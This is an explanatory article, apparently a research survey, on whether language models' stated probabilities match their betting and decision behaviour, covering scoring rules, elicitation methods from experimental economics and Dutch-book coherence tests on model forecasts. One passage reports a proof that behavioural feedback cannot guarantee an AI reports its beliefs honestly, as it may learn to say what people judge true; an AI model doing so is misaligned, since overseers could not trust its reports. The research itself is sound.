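# Betting and choice behavior as tests of language model credences

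## What a credence is and how a choice could reveal one

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, that guides choice. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain takes an umbrella, while someone with a credence of 0.05 leaves it at home. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have used the idea for about a century, partly because knowing only whether people believe a claim explains too little of what they do. For example, a doctor who thinks a patient is probably healthy may still order a test because she has some credence that the patient is ill.

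Language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, state probabilities when asked. A model that reads a patient's record may put the chance of kidney disease at 35 percent, but it doesn't follow that the model has a degree of belief of 0.35, or any degree of belief at all. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry that the number might be an isolated piece of text, unconnected with anything else the model writes or decides. The model's choices offer a way to check. If a model that states 35 percent also bets, orders tests, looks things up and declines to answer roughly as someone who believed the chance was 35 percent would, the number has some connection to what the model does.

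Whether 35 percent is a good estimate is a separate question. Most research on models' probabilities has studied calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match frequencies. When a model is well calibrated, claims it gives 70 percent come true 70 percent of the time. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision maker can sincerely hold badly calibrated beliefs. A model can also state well-calibrated probabilities but act on something else.

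### From bets to degrees of belief

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed in the 1920s that a person's degrees of belief show in the bets the person accepts, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti reached much the same idea soon after. In de Finetti's version, imagine a ticket that pays one euro if it rains tomorrow. The price at which someone would as happily buy the ticket as sell it is that person's credence in rain: 70 cents, 0.7. (Prices that break the laws of probability leave their owner open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.)

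In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of probability. He now treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. On this view, to assign someone credences is to claim that their choices are consistent in a certain way, whatever they feel when they make them.

Expected utility is the value of each outcome of an option, weighted by its probability and summed. For an option a, with s running over the ways the world might be,

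EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

where P(s) is the chooser's credence in s and u(a, s) is how much the chooser values what a brings about in s. An expected utility maximizer takes the option with the highest total. The formula contains two unknowns, the credences and the utilities, and an observer sees neither of them. Most of the difficulties in this subject start there.

Now take a bet that wins r points if an event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Declining leaves the score at zero. Suppose, for the moment, that the chooser cares only about points and values each one equally. With a credence of p in the event, the bet is worth

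p × r − (1 − p) × 1 = p(r + 1) − 1

and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). That fraction is the decision threshold, the probability at which the chooser switches from declining to accepting. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put bets of this form to models with r set at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

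They also describe a case, used as the worked example here, in which a model puts an event at 60 percent and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1. With p = 0.6 and r = 2, the bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. Declining is worth 0, so the model should accept. Refusing would make sense for a chooser whose credence was below one third.

A single bet shows only whether a credence is above or below a threshold. Several bets at different odds narrow the range. A chooser who accepts at r = 9 and r = 4 but refuses at r = 2 has, on these assumptions, a credence between 20 and 33 percent. No credence fits a chooser who accepts at r = 2 and refuses at r = 9, since anyone who accepts a bet should also accept it at better odds.

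The classic objection is that people refuse bets for reasons unrelated to belief, for example because their religion forbids gambling or they can't afford to lose. Ramsey conceded much of this in "Truth and Probability", the essay to which the 1929 note is a postscript. He thought the method fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, and because some people enjoy the excitement of a bet while others dislike it. A language model might also refuse bets for reasons unrelated to its credences, such as a trained reluctance to gamble or a habit of caution in medical matters. The method is still usable, but experimenters can infer a low credence from a refused bet only after excluding other reasons for refusing. To do that, they can vary the payoffs, describe the same payoffs in different words, and repeat the question in a fresh conversation.

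### Three numbers to compare with a choice

Researchers usually compare what people bet with what they say. Language models offer more to compare because of how they produce text. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", which should make "Louisiana" likely and "banana" very unlikely. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

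A *stated probability* is the number a model writes when someone asks how likely something is, or how likely its answer is to be right. Anyone with access to the model can get one. A *token probability* is the probability the model gives to an answer token, such as T or F, before the software samples one. The researcher asks a true-or-false question and reads the value directly, which requires access to the model's output probabilities. *Sampled confidence* is the share of repeated runs in which the model gives the same answer. Measuring it takes many runs but no special access.

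These measures can give different values for the same question. Suppose a model must answer T or F to whether the Danube flows through Bratislava. It gives T a probability of 0.72 and F a probability of 0.18, and the remaining 0.10 goes to tokens that aren't answers, such as the first word of an explanation. A researcher who counts only T and F gets 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. When asked to state its confidence as a number, the model writes "95 percent". When allowed to reason before answering, it answers "true" in all twenty runs, which gives a sampled confidence of 1.

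The figures are invented but plausible. The token probability comes from a single pass through the model, before any reasoning. The stated probability is generated text, so it depends on how people write about confidence and on later training. Yamin and colleagues note that this training may lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. Sampled confidence measures how stable an answer is across runs. A chooser who was 60 percent sure a statement was true, and always gave the likelier answer, would say "true" twenty times out of twenty. The share of runs approaches the token probability as the number of runs grows only if the model answers immediately, without reasoning, and the software draws tokens at exactly the model's probabilities.

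Reasoning adds further variation to a model's stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, reason several times about the same case, then drew several stated probabilities from each stretch of reasoning. They did this for 30 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, guessing hidden roles in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case came from differences between the stretches of reasoning. So a probability stated in one run is only one sample, and a bet made in another run may follow different reasoning.

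In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) raise a more basic doubt about token probabilities. They argue that a model's probabilities attach to strings of words, whereas credences attach to propositions, which many different strings can express. The credences for a sentence and its negation should sum to 1, but their probabilities as strings sum to less because the model also gives some probability to other strings. Every logical truth should also have a credence of 1, but a distribution over separate strings cannot give 1 to all of them. They conclude that language models will place pathological bets.

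The proof holds for the probability that a model will *produce* a given sentence. It is a weaker objection to the measure that most betting studies could use, the probability of T after a question *about* a sentence. The sentence and its negation then appear in separate questions, each with its own distribution over answers. The two probabilities of T can sum to 1 but don't have to, so researchers need to check.

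### What it would take for a model to have credences

The studies of betting mostly rest on a modest account of belief, the *functional credence reading*. On this account, a model has credences if some state of it plays the role credences play in guiding choices. The model doesn't need to be conscious or feel sure of anything. A skeptic could still ask whether a model believes anything, even if its bets fit the probabilities it gives perfectly.

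Philosophers of mind proposed similar ideas earlier. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's desires and circumstances. It also quotes Daniel Dennett, who counted any system as a believer if one can predict its behavior well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a model's internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on matters the model should get right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, and uniform across subjects. The fourth condition, *use*, bears most directly on choice. It requires that the model tend to draw on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when producing output. In their example,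 a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Suppose a researcher finds the internal state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and pushes it toward false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state was guiding its recommendation.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold a less demanding view. Smolin and Wilder quote them as saying that a system has particular beliefs and desires just when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This is a form of interpretationism, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, add that it requires neither consciousness nor any particular internal correlate. In a comment on the Substack pauldfr, Goldstein argues that beliefs exist if the best theory of behavior includes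 them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best theory of the geological data includes them. He doesn't regard such beliefs as second-rate or "as if" beliefs. He also holds that each conversation with a model is its own agent, with its own beliefs, which fits the finding that different stretches of reasoning lead to different numbers.

These accounts differ on what a betting experiment can establish. For an interpretationist, if a model's many choices all fit one credence, that is enough for the model to have that credence. For Herrmann and Levinstein, such a fit is at most a reason to look for the state responsible. They judged bets and scoring rules (payment schemes that reward honest forecasts) ineffective for models, because a model cannot receive the payment and it's unclear that it would care about money if it could.

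That pessimism seems right about any inference that depends on knowing what the model wants, but it applies less to a test of only whether choices shift in step with a number. Yamin and colleagues use such a test. They assume no particular utility and present their work as a way to put the *use* condition into practice from outputs alone. Herrmann and Levinstein also based their case partly on how little models did in 2024 besides answer prompts. Models that act over many steps now produce much more behavior to examine.

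### When the choice and the number disagree

The model that states 60 percent and refuses the bet at 2:1 may have no credence in the event. The number and the refusal would then be responses to separate prompts, with no common state behind them, and no single probability would help an observer predict the model's other bets on the same event. This is the only explanation of the refusal that counts directly against the functional credence reading.

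A model's bets may also disagree with its stated probability because the stated probability is a poor measure of its credence. The model may have something that works as a credence of 0.3 and still write "60 percent". In that case, it should consistently accept bets at long odds and refuse them at short ones, switching at odds that correspond to about 0.3 rather than 0.6. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating a belief as a hidden quantity that every answer, including the stated probability, measures with some noise.

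The utility may be the problem, since the threshold of one third holds only if a point lost matters as much as a point won. If losses weigh k times as much as gains, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × k, which is negative when k exceeds 3. A chooser who dislikes losing that much would refuse the bet, and the refusal would be consistent with a credence of 0.6.

This defense is too easy to make if utility may vary freely from case to case. As Yamin and colleagues observe, any behavior then maximizes some utility, because one can assign the highest utility in each case to whatever the model did. They therefore let utility depend only on the action and the true state of the world. Without some restriction of this kind, a mismatch can't count against anything.

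The model may also have misread the offer. If it takes "2:1" to mean that it would lose 2 points or win 1, the threshold for accepting rises to two thirds, and refusing at 60 percent is correct. Restating the bet helps detect this. Smolin and Wilder present each decision as a bet, as an instruction to act above a given probability, and as a penalty for each of the two kinds of error. A model that maximizes expected points would treat all three alike. In the weaker models, the threshold shifted with the wording and was often higher for the bet, though they note that risk aversion could also explain the higher threshold.

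Finally, chance may have produced the refusal. Software usually draws a model's output at random from its probabilities, and a chooser can be sensitive to expected utility without always taking the better option. Under the logit model, a standard formula from economics, the probability of accepting a bet is 1/(1 + e^(−b × EU)), where EU is the bet's expected utility and b sets how sharply choice responds to it. With b = 1 and a bet worth 0.8 points, the chooser accepts 69 percent of the time and refuses 31 percent. One refusal is therefore weak evidence. A better test is whether acceptances become more frequent as the stated probability rises. If they never do, the stated probability plays no part in the choices.

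As Smolin and Wilder remark, people also show most of these inconsistencies. If framing effects meant that a chooser had no credences, humans would have none.

### When they agree

A match between the model's stated credence and its choice also has rival explanations, and the simplest is copying. Suppose the model has already said in the conversation that it puts the event at 60 percent, and the researcher then offers the bet. The model can choose by comparing 0.6 with the bet's break-even probability of one third, and it could do the same with a number the user had made up. The agreement would show that the model can apply a decision rule to text in front of it.

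Yamin and colleagues deal with this by asking for the probability and the action in separate contexts, so the model doesn't have either answer in its context when it gives the other. They can do this because each new conversation with a model can start from the same state. Experimenters can't do the same with people, because asking a person for a belief can affect what the person does next.

Even with separate contexts, a model can write out a fresh estimate in its reasoning before it decides on the bet. This is not an objection on the functional reading of credence, because an estimate that the model forms from the question and then acts on functions as a credence.

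In a harder case, a model might state high probabilities for claims that sound familiar and also accept bets on them, without tracking whether they are true. Herrmann and Levinstein found a similar problem with probes, small programs that try to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Probes that did well on plain factual statements were over 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included negated sentences. A comparable test for bets would offer even odds on a claim and, separately, on its negation. A model that chooses by familiarity may well accept both bets, although no credence in the claim would make both favorable.

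A model's choices can also match its stated probabilities without depending on them. If every stated probability in a study is above one third and the model accepts every 2:1 bet, the two match perfectly, but a model that always accepted bets would score just as well. Random behavior can pass a badly chosen test too. Yamin and colleagues use one check that a model passes if its actions carry no information about the truth beyond what its stated probability carries. As they point out, an agent that acts at random and reports random numbers passes, because its actions carry no information. They therefore pair this check with a second one, which tests whether choices change as the stated probability changes and requires cases whose stated probabilities differ.

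## Elicitation methods from experimental economics

Bets at fixed odds narrow a credence to a range. Experimental economists usually want the exact number, but people who are simply asked for it may answer carelessly or say what sounds good. Since the 1950s, economists and statisticians have designed payment schemes under which the honest number earns the most. Most later schemes fix a flaw in an earlier one.

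### The quadratic score

The obvious payment scheme, in which a forecaster earns the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, rewards exaggeration. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a forecaster who believes the chances are 70 percent sun, 20 percent cloud and 10 percent rain. If she reports this, she earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 on average. If she claims to be certain of sun, she earns 0.7 on average.

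Under a *proper scoring rule*, reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the quadratic score. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be the reported probability. The payment is 1 − (r − y)². A chooser with credence p expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p + 2pr − r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and lowers the payment otherwise. Anyone trying to maximize their average payment therefore does best by reporting p. The Brier score, the standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average of (r − y)² over many events, so lower scores are better.

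Under this rule, misreporting by 5 percentage points lowers the expected score by only 0.0025, so even a weak motive to shade a report can outweigh the incentive to report honestly. Neyman also describes the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more heavily, and someone who gave the actual outcome zero probability scores minus infinity.

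### How risk aversion bends the report

Now suppose that the chooser's utility is the square root of the payment, so that extra money matters less the more of it she gets. Her credence is 0.8. She will pick the r that maximizes

0.8 √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 √(1 − r²)

Setting the derivative to zero and squaring gives 16(1 − r)³(1 + r) = r³(2 − r), which holds at r ≈ 0.74. An honest report of 0.8 would pay her 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A report of 0.74 would pay about 0.93 and 0.45. This lowers her average payment only from 0.840 to 0.836 and raises her worse payment by about a quarter.

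Risk aversion pulls reports toward one half, so anyone who takes them at face value would mistake caution for uncertainty. In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert construct a scoring rule that keeps this distortion within a fixed bound as long as risk aversion is limited. Other methods aim to remove the distortion entirely.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, use the squared error to set the chooser's chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of her payment. The chooser reports a probability r for an event. Once the outcome is known, the experimenter computes the squared error (r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the error is below the random number, the chooser wins the prize, say $10. Otherwise she gets a smaller prize or nothing.

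Her chance of winning is 1 − (r − y)², the same expression that was previously the payment. Averaged over the event, it is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which again peaks at r = p. But only two outcomes are now possible, $10 or nothing, so her expected utility is

u(0) + P(win) × [u(10) − u(0)]

and whatever the shape of u, she does best by maximizing her chance of winning. With a credence of 0.8, an honest report wins 84 percent of the time and a report of 0.74 wins 83.6 percent of the time. The lower report no longer buys any insurance in return. In experiments with people, Hossain and Okui found that predictions came closer to the true probability under this rule than under the quadratic score.

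### Matching the event to a lottery

Another approach adapts a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak designed to find the lowest price at which someone would sell an object. The seller names a price, then the experimenter draws one at random. If the random price is higher, she sells at that price; otherwise she keeps the object. Her named price affects whether she sells but not the price she receives, so she has no reason to name anything except her true minimum.

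For beliefs, the "price" is a chance of winning. The chooser states r and the experimenter draws a random x between 0 and 1. If x is above r, she gets a lottery that wins the prize with probability x. Otherwise she gets a bet that wins the same prize if the event happens. Her overall chance of winning is

r × p + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2

so the honest report is best once more, with half the penalty for error. The number she should state is her *matching probability*, the chance at which she would as happily hold the lottery as bet on the event. If her credence is 0.8 and she states 0.74, the lie hurts her only when x falls in between. She might then receive a 77 percent lottery in place of a bet she thinks is worth 80.

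Edi Karni proposed a version of this in 2009, and *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) groups it with clock auctions. In the auction form, a displayed chance of winning rises from zero, and the chooser competes with a dummy bidder that will drop out at a secret random point. If the dummy drops out first, the chooser gets the bet on the event, and if she drops out first, she gets a lottery whose chance of winning equals the dummy's drop-out point. She should drop out when the display reaches her credence.

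A choice list breaks the same comparison into rows. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), participants guessed a quantity and then faced 101 rows, each offering a choice between "stick to your guess" and a chance of winning $3. That chance rose from 0 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the last. The row at which a participant switches to the lottery shows how confident she is that her guess is within 3 percentage points of the truth. Participants named only their switch point, and the experimenters filled in the rows. This saves time, but it guarantees a single switch and so hides anyone whose choices would have gone back and forth.

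### What the methods still assume

All these methods take for granted that the prize is worth the same to the chooser whichever way the event turns out. Suppose that winning is worth v₁ to her if the event happens and v₀ if it doesn't. Under the binarized rule, her best report is then

r = p v₁ / (p v₁ + (1 − p) v₀)

Someone with a credence of 0.6 who values the prize twice as much if the event happens reports 0.75, the same as someone with a credence of 0.75 who values the prize equally either way. Tsakas shows more generally that for any credence, some pair of utility functions, one for each way the event could turn out, produces the same choices. So even if we observed every choice a person would make between such bets, we couldn't determine their credence.

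His own example is a Democrat forecasting an election, who may overstate her party's chances because she has a stake in the result. A language model might face something similar in medicine. If its training has made being right about sick patients count for more than being right about healthy ones, its reports of disease will run high without any error in its credences. (Whether a promised prize means anything to a model in the first place is a further question.)

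Tsakas proposes a partial remedy. After the belief report, the experimenter offers a choice between two coin tosses. The first pays either both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, or neither. The second pays either the prize alone or the donation alone. The donation makes a Democratic win slightly more likely, so someone who values the prize more if the Democrats win wants the two together and picks the first toss, which shows that her report was too high. Picking the second shows that it was too low, and indifference shows that it was honest. The test gives the direction of the misreport but not its size.

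Comparing an event with a lottery also requires *probabilistic sophistication*, which *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice* describes as treating the event as if it had a definite probability. Language models may not do this. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had several small models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families choose between a gamble on an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and a gamble on an urn with 50 balls in unknown proportions. Most of them picked the known urn almost every time, far more consistently than people usually do. A chooser that avoids unknown odds in this way will prefer a 45 percent lottery to a bet on an event it has no reason to think is less than 50 percent likely, so its matching probability will be too low. Experimenters can detect this by matching the event and its negation separately and checking whether the two probabilities sum to less than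 1. The binarized rule has a related weakness, because a report of 0.5 gives a 75 percent chance of winning whether or not the event happens, which would attract anyone who dislikes unknown odds.

The experimenter must also learn how the event turned out. If a human judge decides what counts as true, the score rewards predicting the judge's verdict. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about an AI's behavior is certain to produce an AI that reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. The AI may instead have learned to give whatever answer people would judge true.

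Separating beliefs from utilities is hard in practice as well as in principle. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fitted a statistical model with unknown beliefs and utilities to simulated choices. The model recovered how sensitive the choices were to expected utility, but its estimates of belief and utility were imprecise, and a change in one could offset a change in the other. Adding lotteries with known probabilities, which should in theory identify the utilities, narrowed the relevant intervals by less than 1 percent at realistic sample sizes. Researchers therefore mostly have to fix either the beliefs or the utilities in advance. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), for example, takes a language model's stated chance of success as its credence and infers its utility from the contracts it accepts.

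### A score as a bundle of decisions

The quadratic score can also be written as an average over many yes-or-no decisions, which lets researchers compare a stated probability directly with choices. If someone loses τ by acting wrongly and 1 − τ by wrongly failing to act, then with credence p they expect to lose (1 − p)τ by acting and p(1 − τ) by not acting. Acting is therefore better when p is above the threshold τ.

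Suppose now that a person reports r, and that the experimenter acts on her behalf in every decision whose threshold is at or below r. If the event happens, the mistakes are the decisions with thresholds above r, and their cost adds up to

∫ from r to 1 of (1 − τ) dτ = (1 − r)²/2

If the event doesn't happen, the mistakes are those with thresholds up to r, and they cost

∫ from 0 to r of τ dτ = r²/2

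In both cases, doubling the total gives the squared error (r − y)², so the quadratic penalty is twice the average loss over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Reporting 0.7 amounts to choosing to act at every threshold up to 0.7 and at none above it. A consistent chooser who made the decisions one at a time would also switch at 0.7.

Other proper scoring rules weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score gives great weight to those near 0 and 1, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) explains that any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule if one takes the best action for the reported belief. With a single threshold, such a rule can't distinguish a report of 0.6 from one of 0.9 if both lead to the same action.

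### Stated probabilities against switch points

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on language models in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each problem was a table of past cases, each with a yes-or-no outcome and zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features, followed by a new case. The correct probability for the new case ranged from 2 to 98 percent in steps of 2. With five orderings of each table, this made 245 problems for each number of features.

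One prompt asked for the probability, announced the quadratic score, and told the model that honest reporting would maximize it. Nine other prompts asked the model to label the new case, with penalties for false positives and false negatives that set thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. A model that uses one probability throughout should assign the positive label up to some threshold and the negative label above it. The table shows how often, in percent, the nine choices followed this pattern.

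| Model and reasoning setting | No features | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3 | 82.0 | 90.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama 4, thinking | 100 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71.4 | 58.8 | 45.3 | 44.5 |

Nine labels chosen by coin flip would be positive up to some threshold and negative from there on only about 2 percent of the time (10 of the 512 possible patterns, including the two in which every label is the same), so even Qwen's choices had a good deal of order. But a model that always gave the same label would score 100 percent, so the switch point also has to move with the evidence and land near the stated probability.

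Sun and colleagues found that stated probabilities closely matched the beliefs inferred from choices for GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning, Gemini and Claude. The two were further apart for Llama and Qwen, and GPT-5.5 did worse without reasoning than with it, even on the simplest tables. The comparison is coarse because thresholds 0.1 apart can only place a belief within an interval of that width. It also excludes every problem on which a model switched more than once. For Qwen with five features, this removes more than half of the problems, probably those where stated probabilities and choices were least related.

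Agreement between a model's stated probabilities and its choices shows little on an easy table, because two careful counts of the same rows will give the same answer. Harder tables are more informative because they allow two readings. The rule behind the data depended only on how many features were active, but the prompt didn't reveal this, and a model could reasonably have looked only at rows identical to the new case. Sun and colleagues measured the extra expected loss from each model's choices as a share of the largest loss at stake. For GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning with five features, this averaged 0.021, but it fell to roughly zero when they rescored the answers against the frequencies in identical rows. The part due to its stated probabilities also fell, from 0.017 to about 0.003. The model apparently departed from the intended answer in the same way when it stated a probability and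 when it chose in a separate conversation, which is better evidence of a common estimate than two correct answers would be.

GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the action that its stated probability implied 87.0 percent of the time. This is only about 9 points above what a chooser would manage by ignoring the costs and always picking the likelier label, if its stated probabilities were spread evenly. When Sun and colleagues removed the table and gave the model its own probability to act on, it chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time. Most of the mismatch could therefore come from trouble weighing the costs, although the model may also have failed to adopt the number it was given. At medium reasoning, agreement was 98.4 percent in separate conversations and 100 percent when the model received the number.

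Their training experiments provide some contrary evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to state more accurate probabilities of severe hail. The cost attributable to its stated probabilities fell by 0.125, but the total cost of the warning decisions it made in a separate conversation fell by only 0.024. Training on the decisions alone cut their total cost by 0.184 but barely improved the stated probabilities. If one state produced both, improvements in one should have carried over to the other. Stating probabilities and making decisions seem to be largely separate skills in this model, unless training on probabilities only changed how it puts an estimate into numbers.

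### Methods that researchers have not tried

No published study appears to measure a language model's belief in an event with the binarized scoring rule, the random-price procedure, Karni's auction or Tsakas's follow-up lottery. Researchers do use truth-inducing payments for the human participants in studies that compare people with language models. For example, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) paid its participants a bonus of up to $3 under a scheme that made honest confidence reports optimal. Choice lists are common in work on models, but they usually measure preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses them to measure attitudes to the environment, among other things.

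Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closest to eliciting a matching probability in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. They had models choose between a stated percentage chance of winning a sum and a chance described only by a phrase such as "likely" or "doubtful". They took the percentage at which a model chose each option half the time as the probability it attached to the phrase. The models ranked the 14 phrases in much the same order, and their numbers were broadly similar to those people give. This method measures how models interpret the phrases, but replacing the phrase with an actual event would make it a test of belief.

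Simpler methods have had mixed results. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair betting odds on their own answers, and GPT-4o, now an old model, offered 1:1 in 81 percent of cases when the question was short. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) let models stake a fictional currency on their judgments and found that judgments backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99 percent of the time. The size of a stake reflects confidence, but it isn't a credence. When winnings are proportional to the stake, a chooser who maximizes average winnings should bet the maximum on any favorable bet, whether it thinks its chance of winning is 55 percent or 95 percent.

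The binarized rule would be easy to try. If a model is risk averse about points, its stated probabilities should be closer to one half when a prompt offers a quadratic score than when the same prompt offers chances of a fixed prize. If these probabilities are the same under both prompts, either the model is not risk averse or the announced payment does not affect its answers.

### What fresh contexts make possible

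People answer all the rows of a choice list in one sitting. They see the range of rows and may drift toward the middle of it, or remember an earlier answer and try to be consistent with it. Experimenters usually pay for one randomly chosen row so that winnings from one row don't affect the next, but they must then assume that people treat each row as if it were the only one. Experimenters can give a model each row in a new conversation, so that it is the only row the model sees. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) does this with lists that measure risk aversion, and gives the model no hint that other rows exist.

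Researchers can also easily repeat the same choice many times. Wang and colleagues gave a model each of 35 lottery pairs 256 times, which they note would be impractical with people. Researchers can also change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Sun and colleagues reshuffled the rows of a table, and compared decisions made with and without the earlier stated probability in view.

A drawback of separate conversations is that a model may form a new estimate in each one, whereas a person who works down a list has one credence throughout. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.35 in half its runs and 0.65 in the other half, and it always decides correctly given that estimate. Across the nine thresholds that Sun and colleagues used, it will always act at 0.1 to 0.3, half the time at 0.4 to 0.6, and never at 0.7 to 0.9. Four of the eight equally likely patterns at the middle three thresholds switch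 more than once, so the model would pass the single-switch test only 50 percent of the time, not much more often than Qwen did on the tables with three or five features.

Testing the model many times at each threshold would distinguish the two explanations. If only the estimate varies, the share of runs in which the model acts can't increase as the threshold rises. If the model is mishandling the costs, it may well act more often at some high threshold than at a lower one.

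## Whether a bookmaker could exploit the stated probabilities

A model that forms a new estimate in each conversation may state inconsistent probabilities. It might put a party's chance of winning an election at 60 percent in one conversation and its chance of losing at 50 percent in another. De Finetti's work on betting offers a way to measure such inconsistencies without waiting for the election.

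### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a forecaster has to buy or sell de Finetti's tickets, each paying 1 if its event happens, at the probabilities she stated. De Finetti proved that a finite set of such probabilities is *coherent*, meaning that some probability distribution fits all of them, if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. In the election example, a bookmaker sells the forecaster both tickets for 1.10 and pays back 1 whoever wins.

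If some distribution fits all the stated probabilities, every bet priced at them has an average profit of zero under that distribution. Every combination of those bets also averages zero, so none can make money in every outcome. If no distribution fits, the n stated probabilities form a point in n-dimensional space that lies outside the convex region of coherent forecasts. A flat surface can separate the point from the region, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

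Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the bookmaker's stake on it, with a negative stake for a bet against. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. They compute

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

which is the largest profit the bookmaker can guarantee per unit staked. Without the cap on stakes, any profit above zero could grow without limit. They also show that this profit equals the smallest e for which one can make the forecasts coherent by moving none of them more than e. A profit of 0.02 therefore means that at least one stated probability has to move by 2 percentage points or more.

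Their worked example comes from a model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day, where z is that return divided by the standard deviation of the stock's last 60 daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to z falling between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to z falling between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to z falling between −1 and 1. The last number should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one:

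(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 = 0.0334/3 ≈ 0.011

The bookmaker keeps the 0.011 wherever z lands. If z lands between −1 and 1, he collects a third on one of the narrow tickets and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise, no ticket pays.

The three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. Since the prompt listed 60 past returns, the model probably counted how many fell in each range and reported the share. It would then have found 47 days in the wide range when it counted the two parts separately and 49 when it counted the whole range at once, so the bookmaker's profit would come from a counting error.

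### The test on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 combinations of a stock and a date from August to December 2025 and asked 15 models the same questions. Dividing the possible values of z at −1, 0 and 1 gives four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session, much as different users would. Of the 365,100 queries in the whole study, 345,500 went to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. The other 14 models answered each of the basic questions once. Answers had four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

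The bookmaker's guaranteed profit averaged 0.002 per unit staked against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and reached 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. It averaged 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Mistral's answers were only a little more coherent than those of a forecaster who answered "50 percent" to all 14 questions. She would lose 0.25 per unit staked, because her probabilities for the four ranges would add up to 2.

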